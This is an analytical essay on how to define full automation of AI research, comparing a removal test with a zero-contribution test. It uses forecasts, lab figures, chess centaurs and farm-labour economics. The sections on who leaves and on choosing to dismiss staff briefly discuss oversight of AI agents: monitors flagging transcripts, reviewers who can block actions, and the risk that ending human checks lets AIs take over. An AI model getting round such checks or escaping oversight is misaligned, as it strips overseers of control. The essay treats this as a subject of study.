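# Human removability and zero human contribution as criteria for full automation of AI research

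## What full automation of AI research is supposed to mean

Full automation of AI research is a proposed milestone in AI development. A lab reaches it, roughly, when AI systems take over the work of producing better AI systems, which human scientists and engineers have so far directed. AI companies work towards the milestone and forecasters predict when it will happen, because many experts expect it to make AI progress much faster. There is less agreement on what it requires of the people who still work at the lab.

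Imagine a lab with 300 human researchers and 50,000 AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents write all the code, run the experiments, read the results and draft plans for the next round. The researchers set broad aims, choose between plans, occasionally overrule one, and approve the most expensive training runs. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described something close to this on her blog Planned Obsolescence, where people give thousands of agents a goal that would take a team several years, and the agents run dozens of experiments by themselves. Suppose also that everyone who knows the lab agrees its AI systems would keep improving at 90% of the current speed if all 300 researchers left tomorrow.

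Two sensible people could agree on every fact about this lab and still disagree about whether its research is fully automated, because they apply different tests. The first calls it fully automated because the company could lose all its researchers and continue at nearly full speed. The second points out that 300 people still account for a tenth of the lab's progress, and sees no reason to call a process fully automatic while people are improving it.

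- The **removal test** is the question whether a lab's research would continue, and how fast, if the lab lost all its human researchers.
- The **zero-contribution test** is the question whether the human researchers a lab still employs add any measurable progress.

The imagined lab fails the zero-contribution test but passes the removal test if a 10% slowdown is acceptable. Cotra sets a looser limit, counting research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow its technical progress by less than 25%, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary".

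A lab's headcount is not a reliable measure of how far its research has been automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, warns that AI could sideline researchers before hiring and firing patterns change, so a lab may be largely automated while still fully staffed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what AIs can do from what companies let them do. It calls research automatable once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, and notes that regulation or slow adoption could keep humans in their jobs after that point.

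*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a stricter definition. Under this definition, the handoff of research to AI is complete only when agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorization. The agents need the authority to do this as well as the ability, so a lab whose researchers only signed off on the work would not qualify.

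### What goes into AI research, and what comes out

AI research is all the technical work a lab does to make its AI systems more capable: coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Toner and colleagues also include the design and manufacture of better hardware. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. Someone writes the code, trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and watches for crashes. Someone then compares the scores and decides whether the gain is likely to hold in a much larger model, where a mistake costs far more.

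Human labour is one input to AI research, and Toner and colleagues divide it between two kinds of job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code, keep experiments running and build the datasets. People in the field use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

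AI labour is the same kind of work done by agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite company figures that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 5.7 workdays of effort for every human workday. Running agents costs money because each one occupies chips.

Experiment compute is the computing power a lab has for running research experiments. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the other 10% going to the final training runs that produce finished models.

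Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list the tasks involved in AI R&D. It groups more than sixty tasks into six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. The imagined lab would score 4 on nearly every task. That score describes who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much progress the lab would lose without its human supervisors.

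The output is the rate at which a lab's AI systems improve on a stated measure, per month or per year. The measure might be an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or it might be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a lab finds ways to reach the same level of capability with less training compute. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary a good deal. Those collected by Cunningham and colleagues include a threefold yearly gain for pretraining, the first big stage of a model's training, and a tenfold yearly gain for the whole training process. A lab's researchers might matter a great deal for one measure and hardly at all for another, so anyone applying either test has to name the measure first.

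If a lab's rate of progress falls by 25%, its AI systems still get better, but an improvement that used to take three months takes four.

### Total and marginal product

Suppose ten equally skilled researchers, working together without AI, make 100 units of progress a month. One leaves, and the other nine share out the work, drop the least promising project and make 99 units. The tenth researcher's marginal product, the extra progress from adding one researcher while everything else stays the same, was 1 unit, or about 1% of the team's progress.

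Since the ten are equally skilled, the same holds for whichever of them leaves. But if all ten leave, progress falls from 100 units to zero. The total human contribution, which is the difference between progress with all the researchers and progress with none, is therefore 100 units. Multiplying 1% by ten gives only 10%, which is too low because the early members added far more than the later ones. The first may have taken the team from 0 to 40, the second from 40 to 60, and each newcomer after that added less.

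In real research, losing any one researcher can make little difference even when the researchers together contribute a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, observe that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to split the most valuable work into parallel pieces. A manager who finds that no single departure affects the lab much has therefore learned something about researchers' marginal product, but almost nothing about their total contribution. This distinction matters most for the zero-contribution test, because "the researchers add nothing" could mean that either their marginal product or their total contribution is zero.

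A shortage of chips can have the same effect. If every chip in the lab is already running a good experiment, one more researcher or another thousand agents would have nothing to run. The marginal product of both is then close to zero, largely regardless of how good the AIs are compared with the humans.

Marginal product can also overstate what each person contributes. If each member of a ten-person team is the only one who knows how to do some essential step, losing any one of them stops the work. Each member's marginal product is then 100% of output, and the ten figures add up to 1,000%.

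### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

People and machines, like people in a team, can be complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the example of farming. Without machines, modern agriculture would probably lose well over 90% of its yields. Without people, it would lose all of them, because the tractors would have no drivers. These losses add up to more than 190% because most of the harvest needs both inputs and is therefore counted twice.

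The general rule takes only a little algebra. Write P(H, A) for a lab's rate of progress with its humans and its AIs, P(0, A) for the rate with the AIs alone, and P(H, 0) for the rate with the humans alone, all with the same experiment compute. Then:

- loss from removing the humans = 1 − P(0, A) / P(H, A)
- loss from removing the AIs = 1 − P(H, 0) / P(H, A)
- sum of the two losses = 2 − [P(0, A) + P(H, 0)] / P(H, A)

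The sum is 100% only when P(0, A) + P(H, 0) = P(H, A), which means the two groups would achieve as much in total working separately as they do together. The figures below are invented, and the first row is based on Cotra's farm.

| Case | Together | Machines alone | Humans alone | Loss without humans | Loss without machines | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm: each needs the other | 100 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 95% | 195% |
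| Separate projects, no overlap | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Each can cover for the other | 100 | 90 | 80 | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The bottom row could describe a lab with so little experiment compute that either group alone would find enough good experiments to keep most of its chips in use. Nobody knows how close real labs are to that. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how far research labour can substitute for experiment compute was inconclusive.

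So we can't measure either loss by the share of work that AIs do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, by November 2026 Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. That figure is compatible with almost any loss from removing the humans. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, each either open to AI or human-only, with the human-only share shrinking as the technology improves. If the lab needs every task, removing the humans stops all of its research even when only 1% of tasks are human-only.

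Cotra thinks something like this was still true when she wrote. She accepts that agents clearly add to productivity at AI companies, but expects that without humans they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She adds that this is "not entirely obvious". If she is right, AI research had not yet reached what she calls adequacy, the first point at which AIs alone make any progress.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a company figure that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This may be direct evidence that people and AI are complements, if the people are supplying judgements that the agent could not make. But they may only be giving permission, in which case removing people and the need for their permission would speed the work up.

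### A comparison with a lab that does not exist

Both tests are counterfactual comparisons between a real lab and a hypothetical one. No one can observe the same lab in the same month both with and without its researchers, so even confident-sounding claims in this area are judgements about what would happen. For example, Chan and colleagues write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is plausible, but no lab has tested it.

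The imaginary lab also needs a fuller description than people usually give it. In Cotra's version, some force prevents all humans from doing research, and giant teams of agents take their places. A harsher version would leave the agents with their old duties and nobody to reassign them. The length of the trial also matters, because the agents could spend the first month following plans that the researchers left behind. A lab that seemed to pass in week three might run out of good ideas by month nine.

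Data exist for comparing the lab with its own past, but that comparison does not measure what the lab would lose without its people. The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on a benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is good evidence that AI labour has added a lot, but people remained in control of the research and used the models largely as assistants.

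Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This is also a counterfactual estimate, since each person had to guess how productive they would be in a version of their job that no longer exists. The 12 and the 1.9 cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to be a reason not to infer a lab's rate of progress from its staff's impressions.

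### Why the definition matters now

A loose definition of full automation did little harm while the milestone was far away, but several labs and forecasters now expect some version of it within a few years. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development work in that time, and possibly all of it. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect to finish handing this work over to AI on a similar timescale, and ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported the same expectation from the labs to a general audience.

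These statements do not all refer to the same event. "Most of the work" refers to a share of tasks, while after a completed handoff no human even authorizes decisions. Cotra's definition allows people to keep contributing up to a quarter of the progress. She argues that precision matters more as the milestone gets closer, because a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

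Better data may not settle disputes about full automation if the term is vaguely defined. Toner and colleagues found that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the start of a self-reinforcing loop, while others see it as a mundane improvement in tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. Unless they first agree on what would count as full automation, both could look at the imagined lab, with its 300 researchers and 50,000 agents, and claim to have been right.

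## The removal test: could the lab dismiss its researchers and keep progressing

The removal test is easiest to pass when any progress counts. A lab passes this version once its AI systems can make the next ones even slightly better with no humans doing research. Cotra calls this point adequacy. In the previous section's notation, a lab reaches it when P(0, A), the rate of progress with the AIs alone, first rises above zero.

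Cotra's farming example shows how demanding even this version is. Seed drills and combine harvesters have greatly raised yields since the year 1000, but the removal loss is still 100% because none of these machines can farm without people. Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that the same is true of every major sector of the economy, so a lab that kept progressing without people, even slowly, would be the first exception.

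### Whether AI research had reached adequacy in 2026

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that technical progress would "basically grind to a halt" if a company fired all its technical staff and tried to have AIs do everything. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) still treated it as obvious that firing every human would stop progress completely. Later in the year, she still thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, but she would no longer have been "totally shocked" to learn that it had.

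She had doubts because agents could already run for a long time, start and instruct other agents, and leave notes for one another. She could imagine tens of thousands of them writing a lot of terrible code and still moving research forward a little over several years.

Her March post explains how this might work. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour job such as debugging a single failing test, but a project that takes many person-months is often a bundle of jobs that take a few weeks each. If agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs, some of them could act as managers, divide a project of any size into pieces and keep records good enough that no agent would need to understand the whole. Cotra doubts that this would fully succeed. Teams benefit from members who grasp the bigger picture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without them might take two months. She also considers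 AIs worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity, so a lab that dismissed its researchers might have plenty of labour but direct it poorly.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an experiment at the company that came close to a small-scale removal test. A team of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

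So agents could keep going without people when they had a clear goal. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A lab deciding what to investigate next year has no such rubric. The experiment is good evidence that agents don't get stuck on every long project, but we can't infer much from it about whether they could run a lab.

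Cotra expects the first moment of adequacy to pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. If a lab's AIs could make progress alone at 2% of the normal speed, the lab could find this out only by sending its researchers home for months and giving up almost all the progress it would otherwise have made. Outsiders would be even less likely to notice, because their information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as Toner and colleagues found.

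### Who leaves

Two people could follow the instruction "fire the researchers and see what happens" and get opposite results. To make the test usable, we have to settle several details, including whether the lab must keep progressing at close to its normal speed or only barely above zero.

Cotra's test removes the "members of technical staff" at the leading company, meaning research leads, engineers and everyone else in that group. One advantage is that the company's own staff list shows who counts in most cases. However, the test leaves managers and executives in place, and some of them make technical decisions. In her January picture of full automation, human researchers still give teams of agents broad goals, such as developing optimization algorithms that learn from less data. If those researchers were gone, an AI or an executive would have to choose the goals.

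That choice may be the most valuable thing people still do. According to Anthropic, people are still better than AI at picking worthwhile problems, telling reliable results from unreliable ones and knowing when to give up on an approach. An executive who spends the week making such choices is doing AI research. The argument for removing managers too is that a lab could otherwise pass the test by moving its best researchers into management.

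A stricter rule would remove everyone who can program, so that the lab could not replace its researchers with engineers from its sales or billing departments. But then the lab might slow down because nobody could fix the billing system. A simpler rule would let these engineers stay but forbid them to do research.

Labs pay data contractors to write example answers for models to learn from, or to grade models' answers. These contractors are often not employees, so a definition of full automation based on staff can miss them. It is reasonable to treat their work as a purchase, like electricity, when asking whether a company could do without its payroll, but a test of whether AI progress still depends on human skill has to remove them too.

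Overseers, who watch for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour and stop harmful actions, have the strongest case for staying, because a lab could need them even if they contributed nothing to capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents and the share of research that AI performs as separate measurements. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of the company's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to humans. People who review 50 cases a week after the agents have acted probably don't determine how fast 30,000 agents work. But a reviewer who sends back a research plan with a better one attached is doing research, so overseers should stay only if they can block actions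 but not improve them.

We could also ask how much the remaining people need to know. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discuss a much later milestone, at which AIs could survive and multiply if every human died. Cotra suggests a weaker version in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work the AI directs. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. In either case, these people supply physical labor but no expertise. The same is true of technicians who replace broken chips on an agent's instructions, so a lab could keep them without weakening the test.

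### Time and compute to reorganise

If a lab dismissed its researchers, many agents would still be waiting the next day for replies from people who had left. A test with no adjustment period therefore measures the disruption from a sudden departure. This is useful to a company that fears a mass resignation, but less useful for judging AIs, because any organisation would struggle if it lost all its senior people overnight.

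Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, allows for this in a related definition. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he defines how much AIs speed up research labour by their effect after a reasonable period of integration, such as six months. During that period the lab may not fine-tune the AIs further or find better prompts and tools for drawing out their abilities. Otherwise, the lab could fail with the AIs it had on the test date and pass with the better ones it had six months later. Greenblatt's six months are for people to learn to work with AIs, whereas in a removal test the AIs would have to do the reorganising themselves.

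The departing researchers' unwritten knowledge makes this harder. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AIs on such knowledge, and that very capable AIs could recover the rest by trial and error. An AI lab is probably an easier case than a chip factory, since much of its work already consists of code and written messages. But a researcher may be the only one who remembers why the team abandoned an idea two years ago. A definition should specify whether the researchers get time to write this knowledge down before they leave.

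Compute raises a similar problem. If each of 300 researchers costs $1 million a year, dismissing them frees $300 million a year for chips. A finance director would count that as a benefit of dismissal, but the extra chips may keep progress going even if the AIs are poor substitutes for the researchers. A test of the AIs' ability should keep the lab's total compute the same with and without the researchers, and let the AIs decide only how to divide it.

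### How long progress must last

The trial has to last longer than the plans the researchers left behind. If agents get stuck within weeks, as Cotra expected in 2026, three months would be long enough to show it. More capable agents might take a year or more to run out of good plans.

A longer trial catches more of these failures, but probably not all of them. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. AIs that could never have such an idea might therefore pass a one-year trial, because human researchers might not have had one in that year either.

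A trial can also be too long, because the AIs become more capable as they improve their successors. A lab that made almost no progress at the start might be doing well by the third year, and its average rate of progress would describe neither period. A reasonable compromise is to run the trial until the lab has used up the plans its researchers left and has trained at least one model that the AIs planned from the beginning.

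### Which progress counts, and who may help

Cotra measures progress on "relevant benchmarks" and doesn't say which ones. The choice can decide the test's result, because AIs are much better at some parts of research than at others. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, cites two results from the same spring that show this. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sped up a small model's training code by an average of 52 times, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. On PostTrainBench, where AIs further train small models to improve their scores, the best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions that human teams had made.

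A lab that dismissed its researchers might lose very little progress as measured by the speed of its code, but it would lose a lot as measured by how well it trains models. Both speeding up code and training models can be scored automatically, which suits AIs. A broad index of benchmarks is harder to pass with only one skill. People should choose the measure before the researchers leave, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later.

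The definition also has to account for human work outside the lab. In Cotra's January wording, one company fires its staff, but researchers elsewhere would keep publishing papers that its agents could read. In her later thought experiment, something prevents all humans from doing AI research, so the agents get no new human ideas. The later version is better for predicting what AIs could do as a civilisation's only researchers, while the January version is closer to a decision that a company might face.

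If the lab can pay outsiders, though, the test becomes trivial, because it could rehire its former staff as consultants. It seems fair to forbid paying outsiders but still let the lab read public research, since every lab already does so and nobody at the lab has to direct that work.

### Clark's milestone

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different milestone, "no-human-involved AI R&D", in his newsletter Import AI in May 2026. He describes it as an AI system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". His forecast for this milestone has become one of the most prominent in the field. Its wording resembles a very strict removal test, though it is looser than Cotra's in one respect.

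| Choice | Cotra: fire the technical staff | Clark: build a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Who leaves | The leading company's technical staff | Everyone |
| Time to reorganise | Open | Open |
| How long progress must last | Open | Long enough to build one successor |
| Measure of progress | "Relevant benchmarks" | A successor, with no minimum improvement |
| Human work from outside | Open | None during the work; older human data and code unclear |
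| Speed without people | More than 75% of normal | Open |

Clark's wording doesn't compare the AI with a staffed lab, so it sets no limit on how much progress may slow without the researchers. Suppose an AI could build a slightly better successor by itself in three years, and the lab's researchers, working with the same AI, could do it in four months. Clark's milestone would already have been met, although dismissing the researchers would make the lab nine times slower. Read literally, his milestone is closer to adequacy than to research at nearly full speed.

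A lab can also satisfy Cotra's definition but not Clark's. If two executives choose the goals and approve every large training run, the lab might fire its technical staff and lose only 10% of its speed, but humans would still be involved.

Clark leaves it unclear how much better the successor must be. In one place he writes of a frontier model that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself". By that wording, an AI that trained a slightly worse copy of itself might qualify. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports this as training "a more powerful successor", which is probably what most readers assume.

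The choice between "build" and "train" also matters, because an agent can train a model without designing anything, by following an existing recipe and fixing any crashes. Clark thinks AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of the engineering, but he is unsure how much of the research it can do. He accepts that uncreative AIs would probably improve themselves more slowly than inventive ones. He also expects the first demonstrations to use models well behind the frontier, which are far cheaper to train. A forecast about frontier models should not count those demonstrations as success.

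Anthropic's June article sets the clearer requirement that the AI be capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and Anthropic judged that no system had reached that point. At the top level of Anthropic's scale for rating automation, as Mint describes it, the AI would have to identify a problem, work out what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involved. Anthropic found no research work at that level in August 2026.

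### Being able to dismiss staff and choosing to

A lab that could do without its researchers may have good reasons to keep them. The law might require a named person to approve large training runs. The owners might want people to decide what the company builds and for whom. In one future that Anthropic considers, AI does most of the development work while humans continue to set research directions and judge results.

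A careful company might also keep people checking its AIs' research for safety, for years after the AIs could work alone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes an unpleasant choice between having people check everything, which slows the work down, and ending the checks, which may give the AIs the power to take over.

Cotra nevertheless doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. She may be right about the industry as a whole but wrong about the last few people in each lab, who are cheap to employ and may be responsible for shutting systems down. On the question of whether AIs could survive without humanity, she foresees a period when people still do some tasks and nobody knows how irreplaceable they are. Labs could easily go through a similar period much earlier.

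Dismissals don't prove that a lab has passed the test, either. A company might fire its researchers to save money, keep progressing for six months by following the plans they left, and then fall behind.

Rules about permission can also distort the test. If only a human may start a large training run, removing every human stops the research, however good the AIs are. On the other hand, Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if AI writes code faster than people can read it. Removing the reviewers would then speed up the lab, but only by dropping a safeguard. To avoid both errors, the comparison should keep the overseers and rules the same with and without the researchers.

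### A definition with every blank filled

These choices can be put together as follows, using Cotra's 25% as the tolerated slowdown:

A lab passes the removal test on a given date if its rate of progress would fall by less than 25% after everyone who does or directs its AI research left that day.

- Researchers, engineers, managers who make technical decisions, and contractors who write or grade training data all leave. Nobody else at the lab may take over their work. Overseers stay and give any approvals that the law requires, but they can only allow an action or block it.
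- The AIs have six months to reorganise, starting from whatever notes the lab already has. In both versions of the lab, total compute is the same and the research agents run on the same models during these months.
- The comparison covers the following twelve months, or longer if the lab needs more time to train a model that the AIs planned themselves.
- Progress means points gained on a broad benchmark index that the judges name in advance.
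- The lab may read published research, but it may not pay anyone outside for research or data work.

Everyone agreed that the lab with 300 researchers and 50,000 agents would keep 90% of its speed if the researchers left, but nobody said when it would reach that speed. Suppose the lab gains 2 points a month on the index with its researchers. After they leave, the agents gain 1 point a month for six months while they reorganise, and 1.8 points a month from then on.

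Under the definition above, only the twelve months after the reorganisation count. The agents gain 21.6 points in that time, while the full lab would have gained 24, so the removal loss is 10% and the lab passes. If we drop the six-month grace period and count the first twelve months instead, the agents gain 6 points in the first half and 10.8 in the second. Their total is then 16.8 out of 24, so the removal loss is 30% and the lab fails.

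Changing the definition can also turn a failure into a pass. A second lab might keep only 60% of its speed without its researchers, short of the 75% it needs. If the definition allowed the lab to buy research from outside, it could hire back fifty of them as consultants, reach 80% and pass with the same AIs.

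## The zero-contribution test: do the remaining researchers add anything

The lab with 300 researchers and 50,000 agents fails the zero-contribution test, because its researchers still account for a tenth of its progress. Suppose the AIs keep improving for two more years, and an executive then tells the board that the researchers no longer add anything. If P(300, A) is the lab's rate of progress with 300 researchers and all its AIs, she could mean any of three things:

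- One researcher more or less would make no difference, so P(299, A) = P(300, A). The researchers' marginal product is zero.
- All the researchers together make no difference, so P(0, A) = P(300, A). Their total contribution is zero.
- The researchers slow the lab down, so P(0, A) is greater than P(300, A). Cotra calls the first point at which this is true supremacy.

A group of researchers can matter a great deal to a lab even when no single departure would. The zero-contribution test is about the whole group, so one resignation can't show whether a lab passes it.

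Supremacy can be defined by output or by cost. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines it as the first point when productivity would rise if the humans left, but she also describes it as when people are no longer worth the overhead of dealing with them or the cost of their food. Suppose the researchers add 2% to the lab's progress, and their salaries would buy enough chips to add 3%. Replacing them with chips would speed the lab up, even though they contributed to its progress. The zero-contribution test should therefore hold compute fixed, as the removal test does.

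### What "obsolete" means in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AIs will reach various milestones. It describes one of them, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as an AI that can fully automate AI R&D, "making all human researchers obsolete". Most readers would take this to mean that the total human contribution is zero, or perhaps negative.

The model uses a weaker definition, given in a footnote. An AI qualifies if its research taste in a present-day lab would be as good as that of an all-human research staff in which everyone was as skilled as the lab's best researcher. It may use 1% of the company's compute for this. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder, meaning that with 5% of the compute it would be as productive as the project's human coders working without AI.

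Both conditions compare AIs working alone with humans working alone. The coding condition amounts to P(0, A) being at least as high as P(H, 0). The total human contribution would be zero only if P(0, A) equaled P(H, A), the progress that humans and AIs make together, which the footnote doesn't mention. The coding condition is much closer to what Cotra calls parity, the first point at which losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the humans. The condition on research taste is stricter because it compares the AI with a staff whose members are all as good as the best researcher.

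The word "obsolete" is still defensible, because if 1% of a company's compute can provide the judgement of an ideal human staff, using another 1% the same way would probably add more than the company's real staff could. But a worker whom a company could easily replace may still be adding something. An earlier definition of the same milestone came closer to implying that human researchers add nothing, because it required the AIs to match the lab's best researchers sped up 30 times and made 30 times more numerous. Three hundred people would add little to that workforce unless they were good at something the AIs were not.

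Matching the best humans and making humans useless are therefore different achievements, and in chess they came many years apart.

### Human and computer teams in chess

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. By 2006, a program running on an ordinary desktop computer could beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik. Yet in "freestyle" tournaments, where entrants could use any help they liked, teams of humans and programs (which players call centaurs) kept outperforming programs that played alone.

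Nickel (2014), who directed one of these tournaments, reports on it in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. Thirty entrants played online, and in each round they could enter the moves themselves, with computer help, or let a program play unattended. After 18 of the 29 rounds, human-computer teams had played unattended programs 96 times, winning 24, losing 13 and drawing 59. The teams scored about 56% of the points, or roughly 54% after correcting for having played White, which moves first, more often.

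That advantage is small and not very certain. If teams and lone programs had been equally strong, the 37 decisive games would still have split at least this unevenly about one time in ten. Entrants also chose when to leave the program alone, sometimes because they were busy, and their computers differed in power. Two entrants with strong hardware often used a private program. It won 4 games against teams, lost 4 and drew 22, so a better program on a better computer apparently helped about as much as a human did.

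Nickel lists how the humans helped. They compared several programs, chose between moves that a program rated as equal, and gave critical positions extra time. They also made operating mistakes, misread evaluations and used up time handling the machines. In one game, a player had a winning queen check, but the programs rated it as no better than a draw. He trusted them and drew. In later tests, one leading program took about three minutes to find the win, and another took 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage.

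By 2017 the advantage was no longer visible. Late in a larger tournament with similar rules, a participant, Ozymandias, compiled an unofficial table in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. The highest-scoring lone programs had 11.5 points from 20 games, while the highest-scoring teams had 11. An unattended program later won the event. The half-point gap doesn't show that the humans made their teams weaker, especially since most of the leaders were drawing at least 85% of their games.

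Human ideas remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), written after Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes older wins that depended on moves the engines had misjudged. In one position, the engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards looked further ahead and found a different rook move that won.

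Engines based on neural networks left him much less to find. He won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one win came from a clerical error. In one game from that final, he had a four-step plan that extended further ahead than the engines could calculate. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw, so he tried something else and drew anyway.

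The date when humans stopped helping chess engines depends on how long the players had to think. In games lasting a few hours, the advantage from human help was small by 2014 and undetectable by 2017, at least 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. When players had days for each move, the advantage lasted a few years longer. AI research may not follow the same timetable, but an AI that outperforms the best human can still benefit from human help.

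Part of the human's help in centaur chess was a task that a program could learn. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that the human's main job was usually to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed, and that a program now makes that choice. A researcher who chooses between the plans of competing AI agents has a similar job.

### Why a human who always defers changes nothing

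Suppose a player always makes the move that the engine recommends. Every game is then the one the engine would have played by itself, so the player neither raises nor lowers the score. Cotra points out that such a player can draw against an AI but is "pure deadweight", because the player still costs money.

This is true only if passing on the moves takes no time. Nickel notes that an unattended program loses no seconds to a human operator and can use all of its opponent's thinking time for analysis. In a timed game, a human who always plays the program's move may therefore do slightly worse than the program alone. The same could happen at a lab where a researcher approves every plan without reading it. The agents would run the same experiments as they would without the researcher, but they would start later because they had to wait for approval.

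A total contribution of exactly zero is therefore unlikely. People whose judgement is worse than the AI's will usually make things worse if they overrule it at random, but they can still help if they know when it is likely to be wrong, as Edwards did. A total near zero may also be the sum of large gains and large losses. If researchers overrule ten plans a month, and five of these decisions gain the lab a week each while the other five lose it a week each, the researchers add nothing on average. But a lab that could tell the good decisions from the bad ones would want to keep the people who made the good ones.

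### Surplus labour on farms

Economists long debated whether millions of farm workers added anything to output. In 1954, W. Arthur Lewis proposed that farms in many poor countries had so many people for so little land that some workers' marginal product was close to zero, or even negative. He argued that factories could hire these people and the country would still grow as much food, as long as the relatives who stayed behind worked harder.

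Basu's *A Theory of Surplus Labour* defines an economy as having surplus labour if part of its workforce can be removed without total output falling. Governments cared about this because they wanted to know whether they could move workers into industry without reducing food production.

In 1964, Theodore Schultz used the influenza epidemic of 1918–19 to test whether India had surplus farm workers. He estimated that India had lost about 8% of its farm workers, while the land and tools were left intact. If these workers had been surplus, the survivors should have sown as much land as before. Instead, the area sown in 1919–20 was just under 4% smaller than in 1916–17, before the epidemic. Schultz concluded that the marginal product of farm labour was not zero.

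The economist Amartya Sen disputed this test in *Surplus labour in India* (Sen, 1967), published in the Economic Journal. Lewis's theory was about one or two people leaving a crowded family farm, where their brothers and cousins could take over the work. But with influenza, some families lost nobody while others lost too many people to work their land, and that land didn't pass at once to families with workers to spare. The area sown could therefore have fallen even if a planned departure of the same number of people would not have reduced output.

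An AI lab could run into the same problem. Suppose 24 of its 300 researchers leave, also 8%. If a rival hired them as an entire team, one line of work may stop. If each came from a different team, their colleagues may cover for all of them. Someone who sees only the headcount and the rate of progress could conclude that researchers matter a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second.

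Sen also distinguished the product of an extra worker from the product of an extra hour of work. Suppose eight relatives each work five hours a day on a farm that needs 40 hours of labour a day. If one leaves, the other seven can grow the same amount by each working about 43 minutes longer, even though each hour of labour is still productive. In the same way, a lab may lose a researcher without slowing down because the others work through the weekend, which can't happen if everybody leaves.

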